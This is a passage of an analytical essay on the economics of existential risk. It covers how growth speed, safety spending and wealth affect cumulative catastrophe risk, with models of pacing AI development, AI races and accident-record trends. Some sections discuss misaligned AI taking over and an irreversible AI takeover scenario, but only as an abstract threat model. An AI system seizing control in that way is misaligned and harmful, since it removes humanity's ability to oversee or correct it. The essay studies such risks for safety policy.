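Transition risk also weakens the earlier result about growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. If technology follows Ȧ = sA^(1+ε), the condition for finite risk up to that date is

α + ζ + ε(ζ − 1) < 0.

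When ζ is zero, this condition reduces to α < ε. In the earlier example, with α = 0.25 and ε = 0.5, civilization had a 90 percent chance of surviving until the singularity. If we keep both values and raise the speed exponent ζ from zero, the total risk becomes infinite once ζ reaches 1/6, so moving quickly through dangerous levels is safe only if the hazard depends very weakly on speed.

### The speed with the least risk

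State and transition risk probably exist together, and a single product A^αȦ^ζ can't represent that, because with any positive ζ the hazard disappears when technology stops. A sum can. Let g be the growth rate of technology and let the hazard be

δ = s + rg^ζ,

where s is now the state hazard and r sets the size of the transition hazard. Technology takes a time 1/g to grow by one unit of log A, a factor of about 2.7. The risk over that stretch is

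s/g + rg^(ζ−1).

The first term falls as growth speeds up. If ζ is 1 or less, the second term doesn't rise, so faster is always safer. If ζ is above 1, the second term rises, and the risk is lowest where the derivative −s/g² + r(ζ−1)g^(ζ−2) is zero. This gives

g* = (s/(r(ζ−1)))^(1/ζ).

At that speed, the state hazard is ζ − 1 times the transition hazard. With ζ = 2, the two are equal.

For example, suppose the present hazard is 0.05 per century at 2 percent growth and, as in the forum reply, 80 percent of it comes from existing dangers and 20 percent from new experiments. With ζ = 2, the safest growth rate is 4 percent a year.

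| Growth per year | Hazard per century | Years for technology to rise tenfold | Risk during that rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.043 | 230 | 0.098 |
| 2% | 0.05 | 115 | 0.058 |
| 4% | 0.08 | 58 | 0.046 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 29 | 0.058 |
| 16% | 0.68 | 14 | 0.098 |

Doubling the growth rate from 2 to 4 percent raises the yearly risk by 60 percent but lowers the total risk of reaching a given level of technology by a fifth. Doubling the rate again, to 8 percent, cancels that reduction.

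The calculation compares speeds over a given range of technology. The total over all time is finite only if s and r also fall as technology advances. If both fall as A^(−0.5), the total is 0.05 at 2 percent growth and 0.04 at 4 percent, and the best speed is the same. If the state hazard falls faster than the transition hazard, the best speed declines over time.

The split and the exponent both matter a great deal. The next table gives the safest growth rate for a civilization now growing by 2 percent a year.

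| State risk as a share of the present hazard | ζ = 1.1 | ζ = 1.5 | ζ = 2 | ζ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 57% | 8% | 4% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 16% | 3.2% | 2% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 1% | 1% |

In their 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that below the risk-minimizing rate, faster growth both raises consumption and lowers cumulative risk, so there is no tradeoff between the two. In a passage that 2PM quotes, they say the safest growth rate can be finite if the hazard is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation, which corresponds to ζ above 1 here. They add that "as long as there is any state risk at all", the safest rate "remains positive".

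The formula for g* is consistent with this, since g* is positive whenever s is, but g* can still be very low. If state risk were 1 percent of the present hazard and ζ were 2, the safest rate would be 0.2 percent a year, a tenth of the present rate. The abstract also claims that the safest rate "may easily be high", which is true only if state risk is substantial or ζ is close to 1.

2PM goes further than the revision and claims that slower progress is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions", but this doesn't follow. Slowing down reduces risk whenever the transition hazard, multiplied by ζ − 1, exceeds the state hazard. With ζ = 2, this condition holds when new experiments cause more than half of the present danger, and many people who worry about AI believe they do.

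### Stopping and slowing down

Under pure transition risk, slowing development differs from halting it because a slower civilization still eventually performs all the experiments that a halt would prevent. With ζ = 1, halving the speed any number of times leaves total risk unchanged, but stopping completely removes all the remaining risk. With ζ between 0 and 1, every slowdown short of a halt increases total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore find that complete stagnation is always the safest path in their transition-risk model, even where faster growth is safer than slower growth.

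Any state risk changes this conclusion. In the example with the 80/20 split, a permanent halt lowers the hazard from 0.05 to 0.04 per century. Because the hazard then stays at 0.04, the probability of surviving forever is zero. Catastrophe becomes more likely than not after about 1,730 years, compared with about 1,390 years if growth continued and the hazard stayed at 0.05.

If both hazards would have fallen as A^(−0.5), the halt does much more harm. Continued growth at 2 percent would have carried a total risk of 0.05 over all future time, and the halted civilization accumulates that much in 125 years.

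A halt is most useful just before a dangerous discovery. The commenter in the 2019 thread would have worried less about halting now than about halting after the invention of a dangerous technology that did nothing for growth. A halt then would leave the danger in place and prevent anyone from developing a remedy.

A pause postpones the experiments without cancelling them. If development later resumes on its old path, the pause leaves the transition risk unchanged for any ζ and adds risk equal to its length times the state hazard. In the example, a century-long pause adds 0.04 to cumulative risk and lowers the probability of survival by about 4 percent. Pausing can therefore reduce total risk only if something gets safer in the meantime.

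### Pacing AI development

Gan's papers on AI combine both kinds of risk with safety knowledge that grows over time. Capability F runs from 0, when AI automates coding, to 1, when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Because this scale is finite, cumulative risk is also finite, and the question is its size.

Gan uses the term "step hazard" for the danger of advancing to a stronger model. In Gan's model, the hazard per month is

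λ = [h(F) + k(F)Ḟ]e^(−S).

Here h(F) is the state hazard of operating a model of capability F, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained (k is not a path exponent here). S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards in the same proportion.

Capability advances at the speed

Ḟ = φ(F)√(xK),

where K is the lab's total computing power and x is the share it devotes to capability research. In the main scenario, K doubles every six months and x is one half. The factor φ(F) rises tenfold over the scale because stronger models do research faster. Safety knowledge grows as

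Ṡ = σy,

with σ = 0.086 a month. The multiplier y is 1 when safety research gets its usual 5 percent of computing power. It rises to 2.16 if a pause moves all capability research into safety, and falls to 0.5 if a pause gives all computing power to customers.

At full speed, the climb takes eighteen months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan took that probability, which is an input to the model, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and scaled h and k to reproduce it. He notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100 at 25 percent, and that median answers in surveys of AI researchers were between 5 and 10 percent. He also assumed, without estimating it, that state hazard and step hazard each cause half of the danger.

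Adding up the hazard by capability gives a cumulative hazard of

H = ∫₀¹ [h(F)/Ḟ + k(F)]e^(−S) dF.

The step hazard k(F) isn't divided or multiplied by the speed, so ζ is 1 for this part of the risk. Slowing down affects the total only by lengthening exposure to the state hazard and giving safety knowledge more time to build up.

We can separate the two effects using Gan's numbers. At full speed, H is about 1.39, and each kind of hazard contributes 0.69. If the lab takes twice as long at every level but has the same safety knowledge there as it would have had at full speed, the state part doubles, the step part stays the same, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 75 to 87.5 percent. At double speed it would fall to 65 percent, and no speed could bring it below 50 percent. The size of this effect depends on the assumed split. If all the danger were step hazard, speed would make no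 difference, and if it were all state hazard, the slower climb would have a 94 percent chance of ending in catastrophe.

So in Gan's (2026) model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, any benefit from slowing down has to come from safety knowledge. Gan calculates that at full speed, reducing the research share enough to add one more month of delay lowers H by 0.083, or about two percentage points of probability. If safety research achieves nothing, the same delay only adds exposure.

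Slowing down can increase total risk even when safety research works. Gan gives the example of a constant state hazard with no step hazard. Knowledge then improves at the same rate over time whatever the lab does, and no greater danger lies ahead, so slower development only adds months of risk. Slowing down helps in his main scenario because most of the danger comes late.

### Where to slow down

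The effect of a delay depends heavily on when in the climb it happens. The state hazard is 0.00235 a month at the start and about 0.60 a month by the end of the full-speed path, even after eighteen months of safety research. A month of waiting at the top is therefore about 250 times as dangerous as a month at the bottom. This is why a short pause at the start lowers H at a rate of 0.117 per month, compared with 0.083 for delay spread over the whole climb.

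Under Gan's "learn-then-replay" policy, the lab spends a year putting all its computing power into safety research, without advancing capability. It then follows the original eighteen-month capability path exactly. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so the lab needs only an eighth of it for capability research, instead of half, and puts the rest into safety. Customers get no computing power for the full thirty months. The probability of catastrophe is 8 percent even if safety research is only 69 percent as productive as in the main scenario. With the main scenario's productivity, his formulas give about 2 percent.

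A steady slowdown takes longer and, at the same productivity, leaves about twice the risk. Gan finds that if three competing labs followed a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, the climb would take 69 months instead of 18 and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1 percent. The labs would have to cut capability research from 50 percent of their computing power to about 0.06 percent, by his formula for arrival dates. The cut is so deep because computing power keeps doubling, which means that halving the research share delays the end of the climb by only about four months.

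Gan doesn't expect labs to choose this on their own. Each one gains commercially by arriving first and counts only part of the hazard that its speed creates for everyone. In his model, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. He concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, wouldn't slow the race, because it requires safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

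Competition between countries creates a similar problem. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, some rules that make the leading country safer raise the risk to the world, because they slow the leader late in development, when its rival can catch up at a dangerous level of capability. A joint pause avoids this but becomes harder to maintain over time. The trailing country would need twelve months to catch up in secret at the start of a pause, but less than six after two years of growth in computing power.

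Labs can also do more safety research without slowing down. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* models a lab that takes the extra computing power from its customers and reaches every capability level on the original date. The best timing of that research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger is lower to begin with. The first reduction nearly halves cumulative hazard.

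### Does time bring safety?

All of these benefits assume that safety knowledge builds up month by month. In Gan's scenario, learning continues at half the normal rate even without any dedicated computing power. A participant in the 2019 thread questioned this kind of assumption, arguing that the resources people spend on safety matter, not the time they could have spent on it. A poor and reckless society might gain little from a delay, and would face its other dangers for longer.

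Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, give a more general reason to wait. They distinguish learning by doing, which requires using a technology on a larger scale, from learning by waiting, as when a side effect appears only after some years. Learning by doing is risky because in their model a technology can't be scaled back. A slower developer can still stop if bad news arrives. In Bostrom's urn, drawing slowly doesn't change the balls, but it may give us time to examine each one before drawing the next.

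They show that a regulator who doesn't know what a company knows, or how far its interests differ from society's, gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the company can scale up in each period. The regulator adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. This supports a speed limit even if ζ is 1 and speed is harmless in itself. However, it doesn't show how low the limit should be, and if all learning came from doing, we would learn nothing by waiting.

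Speed might also be dangerous in itself, which Gan's step hazard rules out. But even with a higher ζ, what safety researchers learn during a delay would affect the risk far more than the slower speed itself. If the step hazard rose with the square of speed (ζ = 2), and each kind of hazard still caused half of the danger at full speed, the formula for g* implies that full speed would be the safest speed at any given level of safety knowledge. With ζ = 3, the safest speed would be 79 percent of full speed, and slowing to it would reduce the probability of catastrophe only from 75 to 73 percent.

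The assumption that the danger ends at the top of the scale matters more. In his main scenario, Gan counts hazard only during the climb, as the AI Futures Project does, reasoning that an expert-level AI still under human control could help make its successors safe. If that didn't happen, the step hazard would disappear when development stopped, but the state hazard of 0.60 a month would remain, and catastrophe would become more likely than not within about five weeks. If safety knowledge kept growing at its usual rate, the hazard would eventually fade, but it would first add about 7 to the cumulative total, five times as much as the climb.

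## When richer societies buy more safety

In the models so far, safeguards improve with technology, time or research, but their cost matters little. In practice, governments ban profitable products and pay for disease surveillance, and rich countries can afford more of this than poor ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second model adds this effect of wealth. In the abstract of their revision, they list it alongside technological solutions as one of two ways development can lower risk.

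### The planner's choice

In this model, the level of technology A is also the most that people could consume. A planner chooses the fraction x of it that they actually consume:

C = Ax.

The remaining fraction, 1 − x, is consumption that society gives up for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning risky ways of producing goods. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄A^αx^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1.

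Because α is positive, every advance in technology makes the world more dangerous if x stays the same. Cutting x by 1 percent cuts the hazard by about β percent, so β measures how well sacrifices work. Since β is above 1, safety spending has diminishing returns.

Replacing x with C/A gives δ = δ̄C^βA^(α−β). If people hold consumption constant and put every gain from technology into safety, the hazard therefore falls only if β is larger than α. Otherwise catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilization.

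The planner values consumption according to

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ),

or ln C if γ = 1. The parameter γ (gamma), called relative risk aversion, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Doubling consumption divides the value of one more unit by 2^γ. If γ is 1 or less, utility can grow without limit, but if γ is above 1, it never exceeds 1/(γ−1). Consumption of 1 is the level at which life is no better than death. The planner discounts future utility at a rate ρ (rho) and weights it by the probability of surviving to enjoy it. Let v be the resulting value of the future to a civilization that has survived so far.

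### Why the hazard rises and then falls

Suppose the planner considers raising consumption by 1 percent. Utility rises by 1 percent of C^(1−γ). The hazard rises by β percent, which costs 1 percent of βδv in expected future value. When some sacrifice is worthwhile, the planner chooses x so that the gain and the cost are equal:

C^(1−γ) = βδv, so δ = C^(1−γ)/(βv).

At low levels of technology, the gain from consumption exceeds the cost even at x = 1, so the planner gives up nothing and the hazard rises as A^α. As technology advances, both the hazard and the value of the future rise. If γ is above 1, the gain from another 1 percent of consumption also shrinks. Eventually the cost equals the gain, and the planner starts cutting x. From then on, the hazard falls as consumption grows.

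Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution first rises with economic growth and then falls. The curve gives an economic reason to expect a time of perils.

### The threshold in risk aversion

Long-run survival requires the hazard to fall fast enough, as the convergence test showed. If technology grows exponentially, whether the hazard falls that fast depends on γ.

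If γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so v approaches a ceiling too. The hazard then falls in proportion to C^(1−γ). Because consumption C grows exponentially, the hazard declines exponentially, so cumulative risk is finite.

If γ = 1, C^(1−γ) is always 1, and the hazard is 1/(βv). Utility is the logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity, so v grows in proportion to time and the hazard falls only as 1/t. This is the borderline case mentioned earlier, in which catastrophe is eventually certain. With β − α = 1 and both growth and the discount rate at 2 percent a year, the hazard approaches 1/t per year, so the chance of surviving to time t roughly halves each time t doubles.

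If γ is below 1, the value of the future grows as fast as C^(1−γ), and the hazard settles at a positive constant. With γ = 0.5, α = 1, β = 2 and the same growth and discount rates, that constant is 0.5 percent a year, so civilization's life expectancy would be about 200 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that growth can shorten life expectancy in this case, because a society that stagnated at a low level of technology might face a much lower hazard.

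Long-run survival under exponential growth is therefore possible if and only if γ exceeds 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use γ = 1.5 and cite macroeconomic evidence that γ is above 1. However, that evidence comes from people at present levels of consumption, and the theorem requires γ to stay above 1 at levels nobody has experienced.

### The minimum speed under optimal policy

Solving the planner's condition for x and putting the result into the hazard function gives, once v is close to its ceiling,

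δ ∝ A^(−η), with η = (β−α)(γ−1)/(β+γ−1).

The planner turns a hazard that would have risen with technology into one that falls with it. In the long run, this is the same as the model in which danger depends only on technology, with a technology exponent of −η. The earlier minimum speed therefore applies. On the path A = (1+t)^k, survival is possible if and only if k exceeds 1/η:

k > (β+γ−1)/((β−α)(γ−1)).

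Trammell and Aschenbrenner give this condition in their 2024 paper but print α − β instead of β − α. This must be a slip, because α − β would make the minimum speed negative.

With α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the exponent η is 0.2 and k must exceed 5. The table shows how this minimum depends on γ for the same α and β.

| Relative risk aversion γ | Minimum path exponent k | Long-run fall in the hazard at 2% growth |
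|---|---|---|
| 1 | none is enough | as 1/t |
| 1.1 | 21 | 0.10% a year |
| 1.25 | 9 | 0.22% a year |
| 1.5 | 5 | 0.40% a year |
| 2 | 3 | 0.67% a year |
| 3 | 2 | 1.00% a year |

A minimum of 5 for k is demanding. Suppose technology grows by 2 percent a year today and its growth slows along a power-law path. If growth takes 300 years to fall to 1 percent, k is 6 and long-run survival is possible. If it takes 200 years, k is 4 and catastrophe is certain, even though technology never stops advancing and the planner always responds optimally.

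### The simulation

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with α = 1, β = 2, γ = 1.5 and both growth and the discount rate at 2 percent a year. The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, with A = 2 and δ̄ = 0.00012 per year. They chose the starting level of technology so that a year of life today is worth four times annual consumption per person, roughly in line with an estimate for the United States.

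The hazard peaks at about 0.18 percent a year around 2049, up from 0.1 percent now. The 65 percent chance of surviving forever corresponds to a remaining cumulative risk of about 0.43. Only about 0.035 of that comes before the peak, and the rest comes afterwards because the hazard falls slowly, eventually by 0.4 percent a year.

In the same calculation, the planner is sacrificing some 70 percent of potential consumption by 2150, yet the hazard has only returned to about its present level. People still consume about three and a half times as much as they do today, because technology has advanced twelvefold.

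Until 2049, however, the planner makes no sacrifice. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this unappealing, since real societies already spend something on safety. In an appendix, they change the hazard function so that the first small sacrifices are extremely effective. The planner then spends a little on safety from the start, while the hazard is still rising, and the long-run results stay the same.

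### Growth and patience

Under optimal policy, an acceleration shortens the time spent at each level of technology. It may also lead the planner to impose stricter safety measures before the growth arrives, because people who expect faster growth have a more valuable future to protect. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that if γ is above 1, any acceleration in this model lowers cumulative risk.

They also compare growth with patience, since a planner who discounts the future less will spend more on safety. They find that proportional changes in technology and in the discount rate can have effects of similar size, but with their parameters, patience has a much larger effect. Late in the simulation, doubling technology at every date lowers the hazard by 13 percent, while halving the discount rate lowers it by 43 percent. Growth has the larger effect only if γ is above 3.

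### When speed is dangerous

If danger comes partly from the speed of development, the hazard becomes

δ = δ̄A^αȦ^ζx^β.

Without policy, an acceleration lowers cumulative risk only if ζ is below 1. With policy, the planner responds to a faster and more dangerous period by cutting consumption. For a given level of technology and value of the future, the hazard then rises with speed only as Ȧ^(ζ(γ−1)/(β+γ−1)). Dividing by the speed gives the risk per unit of technology, which falls as speed rises if

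ζ < 1 + β/(γ−1).

With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the limit is 5. Suppose ζ = 2 and α is low enough for survival to be possible. Doubling the speed would quadruple the hazard if x stayed the same. Under optimal policy, it raises the hazard by only 32 percent, and the risk of crossing a given range of technology falls by a third. But the planner has to cut consumption by 43 percent while the burst lasts, which few governments could do.

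The weaker condition applies only to brief accelerations after safety spending has begun. Before spending begins, the limit is still 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn that their hazard function understates the cost of safety when many experiments happen at once, because it assumes the same spending protects against all of them. That assumption is reasonable for wastewater monitoring, which can detect a pathogen from any laboratory, but not for safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy.

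Wealth can also persuade a planner to stop. In Jones's roulette model, with γ above 1 and no other way to reduce the risk, the planner halts technology at the level

Â = ((δ̄+γ−1)/δ̄)^(1/(γ−1)).

With δ̄ = 0.05 and γ = 1.5, this is 121, or about 13 times the present level in the simulation. At that point, further consumption is not worth the risk taken to get it.

### Other hazard functions

The thresholds above come from one convenient formula. In an appendix, Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove a more general result for γ above 1. It covers any smooth hazard function that meets three main conditions: the hazard disappears if society gives up all consumption, the returns to sacrifice never increase, and the hazard responds at least as strongly to x as to technology.

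Survival is then possible if consumption under the optimal policy grows at least as fast as t^(1/(γ−1) + ε) for some ε > 0. Catastrophe is certain if consumption grows more slowly than t^(1/(γ−1)) and a 1 percent cut in x never reduces the hazard by more than some fixed percentage. Consumption has to grow faster than t² when γ = 1.5, and faster than t^10 when γ = 1.1.

Some functions in this class rule out survival. If δ = Ax, the hazard equals consumption, so better technology doesn't make a given standard of living safer. The planner eventually stops consumption growth, so the hazard stays constant and catastrophe is certain however fast technology advances.

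The hazard eventually falls faster if safeguards are redundant. Suppose every unit of consumption could cause a catastrophe, but only if all of its safeguards fail, and each safeguard fails independently with the same probability. Each additional safeguard then multiplies the hazard by the same fraction. With the simulation's growth rate and γ, the hazard eventually falls by 1 percent a year instead of 0.4 percent. Adding safeguards would help much less if they didn't fail independently, for example because one design flaw could defeat them all.

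### When policy falls short

The argument depends on a planner who responds to growing wealth. If governments always spent the same fraction of output on safety, x would stay constant, the hazard would rise as A^α, and catastrophe would be certain. A weaker response than the planner's can be enough, but the margin is small. In the simulation, the planner eventually cuts x by 1.2 percent a year. If governments cut it by 1.1 percent a year, the hazard would still fall exponentially. At 1 percent, the hazard would stop falling and the probability of surviving forever would be zero.

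A government that undervalues survival by a constant factor does less harm. If it puts a tenth as much weight on the future as the planner does, it starts spending on safety about 75 years later, when the hazard has reached almost 0.8 percent a year. From then on, the hazard is about six times as high as under the planner. Cumulative risk is still finite, but I estimate that the probability of survival drops from 65 percent to about 12 percent.

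Real governments may be at least this far from optimal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that $400 billion of well-targeted spending over ten years would reduce the probability of existential catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85 percent. With 8 billion people alive, that is $50,000 or less per life saved. The simulation values a year of life at four times annual consumption, so $50,000 is worth less than a year and a half of an average person's life. The spending would therefore be well worth it even for a government that cared only about people alive today.

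Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, which is 0.25 percent of what Shulman and Thornley propose spending each year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think Ord's figure greatly understates the total, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and many programmes that also reduce smaller disasters. But they acknowledge that Shulman and Thornley consider present policy far from optimal, even at a conventional discount rate.

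The same estimate suggests that safety is cheaper than in the simulation. If $400 billion achieves this much, β is about 87 for the first sacrifices, compared with 2 in the simulation. Even if the estimate were eighty times too optimistic, β would be slightly above 1. A value above about 4.5 would make some spending worthwhile today, and if β stayed at 87, the minimum k would fall from 5 to about 2. However, long-run survival depends on β after society has given up most of its potential consumption, and the returns to the first $400 billion are weak evidence of what β would be then.

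Critics of Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft raised a broader version of this problem. The draft also treated the exponents in the hazard function as fixed, but they could change if safety technology becomes much more powerful or people switch to safer goods. Estimates based on today's economy could then be too optimistic or too pessimistic about survival. The critics also doubted that governments know the exponents or spend optimally. They still thought the draft supported the weaker conclusion that richer people have more reason to pay to protect their future. They also thought a time of perils could follow from this without a long list of special assumptions.

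According to Harris, Thorstad raised a different objection, that the earlier model made danger depend on consumption, while the most worrying risks probably come from technology. In the newer model, technology itself is dangerous, but the planner can still reduce the danger as far as necessary by restricting how people use technology. This is plausible for nuclear power stations but less so for a pathogen that a single laboratory could build from published methods. If some hazard remained even at x = 0, no amount of wealth could make cumulative risk finite.

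In their conclusion, Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that bad policy can reduce or reverse the benefit of acceleration, as in their fixed-schedule counterexample, and they ask for more research on how policy goes wrong. But they maintain that a slowdown lowers cumulative risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the safety gains from growth. They also say they are not arguing against regulation, since growth makes civilization safer in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. 2PM's claim that growth "builds its own seatbelts" leaves out most of these conditions.

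### Races

Competition can prevent a rich society from buying safety even when its citizens want it. Carl, commenting on Aschenbrenner's 2019 forum post, argued that fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous weapons however much their people consume. Greater wealth makes survival more valuable, but it doesn't make disarming before rivals do any safer.

The draft paper *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026) presents two models of such a race. In one, racing raises consumption, and the competitors stop racing once they are rich enough, much as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner would begin to pay for safety. But the result is often inefficient. In the other, teams competing to build powerful AI may invest less in safety than a planner would. A large lead helps, because the leading team can then choose the socially optimal level of safety and still win.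 Trust between the teams also improves the outcome.

In Gan's scenario, a rival limits how much safety a society can buy, however much it spends. Suppose regulators cap the monthly hazard from AI at close to 1 percent but can't delay any milestone by more than a year, because a rival would catch up. Without safety research, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the cap. Reducing it to the cap would take at least 17.2 months with all computing power devoted to safety research, and the deadline allows 30 months for all of development. If the productivity of safety research were less than 57 percent of Gan's main estimate, no policy could meet both limits.

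The price of safety is modest if research is productive enough. Spending a year on safety and then following the original development path would cost customers 13 percent of the value of their AI services over five years. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's terms, many societies would be rich enough to pay that, though this doesn't settle whether they could safely let a rival catch up.

### If people lose control

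In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) study what happens if AI takes over society's main decisions. They expect competition to push people toward handing over these decisions, since firms that keep slow human managers would lose to firms that don't. In one of their scenarios, the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, so faster growth brings catastrophe sooner.

If consumption grows exponentially, that hazard rises linearly and cumulative risk grows with the square of time. Catastrophe is eventually certain at any growth rate, but the median time until it happens is inversely proportional to the square root of the growth rate. Growiec and Prettner think AI could raise growth to 20 or 30 percent a year. Going from 2 to 20 percent would shorten the median time by about two thirds.

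Growiec and Prettner's model differs from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's mainly in that nobody can respond to the rising danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner can change how much to spend on safety at every date, so it makes sense to get rich first and pay for safety later. Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover to be irreversible, and argue that people would have to ensure beforehand that the AI's goals were compatible with human welfare, so any later wealth would come too late to pay for that work.

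They find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and might decide not to build such AI at all if the risk couldn't be eliminated. This can change if utility has no upper limit, which requires γ to be 1 or less. The assumption that γ is above 1, which makes long-run survival possible in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, therefore also makes the planner less willing to gamble on growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that in this case faster growth brings most of its consumption benefits in the short run, while the losses from a catastrophe are permanent.

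Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is investing alarmingly little in AI safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner recommend measures against risk only when they are well targeted and barely slow general technological progress. For AI, the choice between these recommendations depends largely on whether governments can still tighten safety policy after the technology arrives.

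## What accident records show about the exponents

The exponents in the examples so far are illustrative. Nobody can measure how the hazard of an existential catastrophe has changed, because none has happened. But machines, airlines and nuclear reactors have long accident records, which show how fast their hazards have fallen. If a hazard falls as t^(−κ), its total over all time is finite only if κ exceeds 1.

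### Reliability growth

When engineers test a new machine, they fix faults as they find them, so failures become rarer. In 1964, J. T. Duane found that cumulative failures, plotted against cumulative operating time on logarithmic scales, form a roughly straight line. L. H. Crow turned this pattern into a statistical model in 1974. According to ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)*, Crow's model treats failures as random events whose rate changes over time, which lets engineers calculate confidence intervals and test the model's fit.

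In Crow's model, the expected number of failures by operating time T is λT^p, where λ sets the scale. The failure rate, which JMP's *Crow AMSAA* (2026) writes with β in place of p, is

λpT^(p−1).

If p is 1, the rate is constant. If p is below 1, the rate falls with exponent κ = 1 − p.

In *Reliability Growth Analysis*, Govan works through an example with p = 0.72, so κ is 0.28. Doubling the operating time then cuts the failure rate by 18 percent, and halving the rate takes about twelve times the operating time. This is a teaching example, but its κ falls within the range of about 0.2 to 0.6 that engineers plan for as a rule of thumb, with higher values for programmes that search hard for faults.

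For any positive p, κ is below 1 and total failures grow without limit. With p = 0.72, each doubling of operating time brings 65 percent more failures than the doubling before it. The conclusion that failures grow without limit comes from applying the convergence test to the engineers' formula, not from the engineers themselves, who use the model for finite tasks. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025), for example, uses it to estimate how many miles self-driving cars must cover to reach a target failure rate.

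### Commercial aviation

Airlines have done much better than this. In a 2024 paper, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT divided passenger deaths worldwide by passenger boardings, using data from the Flight Safety Foundation, the World Bank and the International Air Transport Association. They included deaths from deliberate attacks as well as accidents. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives their results.

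| Period | Boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk per boarding fell 39-fold from the first period to the last, or about 7 percent a year. It roughly halved every decade, and Fortune (2025) notes that the improvement didn't slow.

A steady percentage fall is exponential, so it has no single κ. If we fit a power law to the first and last periods anyway, κ depends on the year we start counting from. It is 1.6 counting from 1968, 3.3 from 1950, and 5.7 from 1920, all of which exceed 1. But with κ = 3.3, the annual fall would have slowed from about 14 percent in 1973 to 5 percent in 2020, and the record has no such slowdown. The exponential fits better, and if it continued forever, the total risk to someone who took the same number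 of flights every year would be finite.

The number of deaths each year also depends on how much people fly. Learmount writes in *Forty-five years of airline safety analysis* that airlines now carry about four times as many passengers as in 1980, which is growth of about 3 percent a year. According to the aviation data company Cirium, airlines typically had about 1,000 passenger deaths a year before 2000, although flying had been getting safer for decades. The average then fell to 680 a year in the 2000s, 304 in the 2010s and about 137 in 2020–2024, when the pandemic also reduced traffic.

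Cumulative risk depends more on the yearly total than on the risk per use. If the risk per use falls as t^(−κ) and use grows as t^q, the yearly total falls with exponent κ − q. A technology with κ = 1.5 therefore fails the convergence test if its use grows as t^0.5 or faster.

On present trends, the total number of future deaths from flying would be finite, because the risk per boarding falls by 7 percent a year while traffic grows by 3 percent. An earlier MIT News article put traffic at roughly 4 billion passengers a year, which implies about 290 deaths a year at the latest risk per boarding. If both trends continued forever, about 6,300 more passengers would die.

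Yearly death counts are a poor guide to whether the trend is continuing, because one crash can account for most of a year's deaths. Learmount reports 420 deaths in 2025, more than half of them in one Air India crash, compared with a recent average of 276.

### Civil nuclear power

Nuclear reactors have improved more slowly, and researchers disagree about whether they are still improving. Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, tested whether accidents become rarer as operators gain experience, which they measured in cumulative reactor-years. They used one list of accidents from the *Guardian* newspaper and a longer one by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool. The longer list shows some learning. Between 1963 and 2010, the accident rate per reactor fell from 0.010 to 0.004 a year, while cumulative experience rose from 96 to 14,704 reactor-years. Fitting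 a power law to those two dates gives

κ = ln 2.5 / ln 153 ≈ 0.18.

That is lower than in Govan's example. Measured in calendar time from the mid-1950s, κ is about one half, which is still too low for a finite total.

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, built a database of 174 nuclear accidents and studied those that cost more than $20 million. A drop of more than half in the accident rate at the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 fits the data better than a steady decline of about 5 percent a year from 1970 to 2014. The decline after 1986 is too small to distinguish from no decline, and Wheatley and colleagues expected the rate to stay near 0.002 to 0.003 accidents per reactor per year.

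In *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) counted only core meltdowns and found ten. They fitted several models to this record. The table shows what each set of results would imply for a fleet of constant size if the trend continued forever.

| Study and data | Finding | Total over all time |
|---|---|---|
| Rose and Sweeting, *Guardian* list | no significant change, about 1 accident per 1,000 reactor-years | infinite |
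| Rose and Sweeting, Sovacool's list | κ ≈ 0.18 in cumulative experience, if a power law | infinite |
| Wheatley and colleagues, since about 1990 | roughly constant | infinite |
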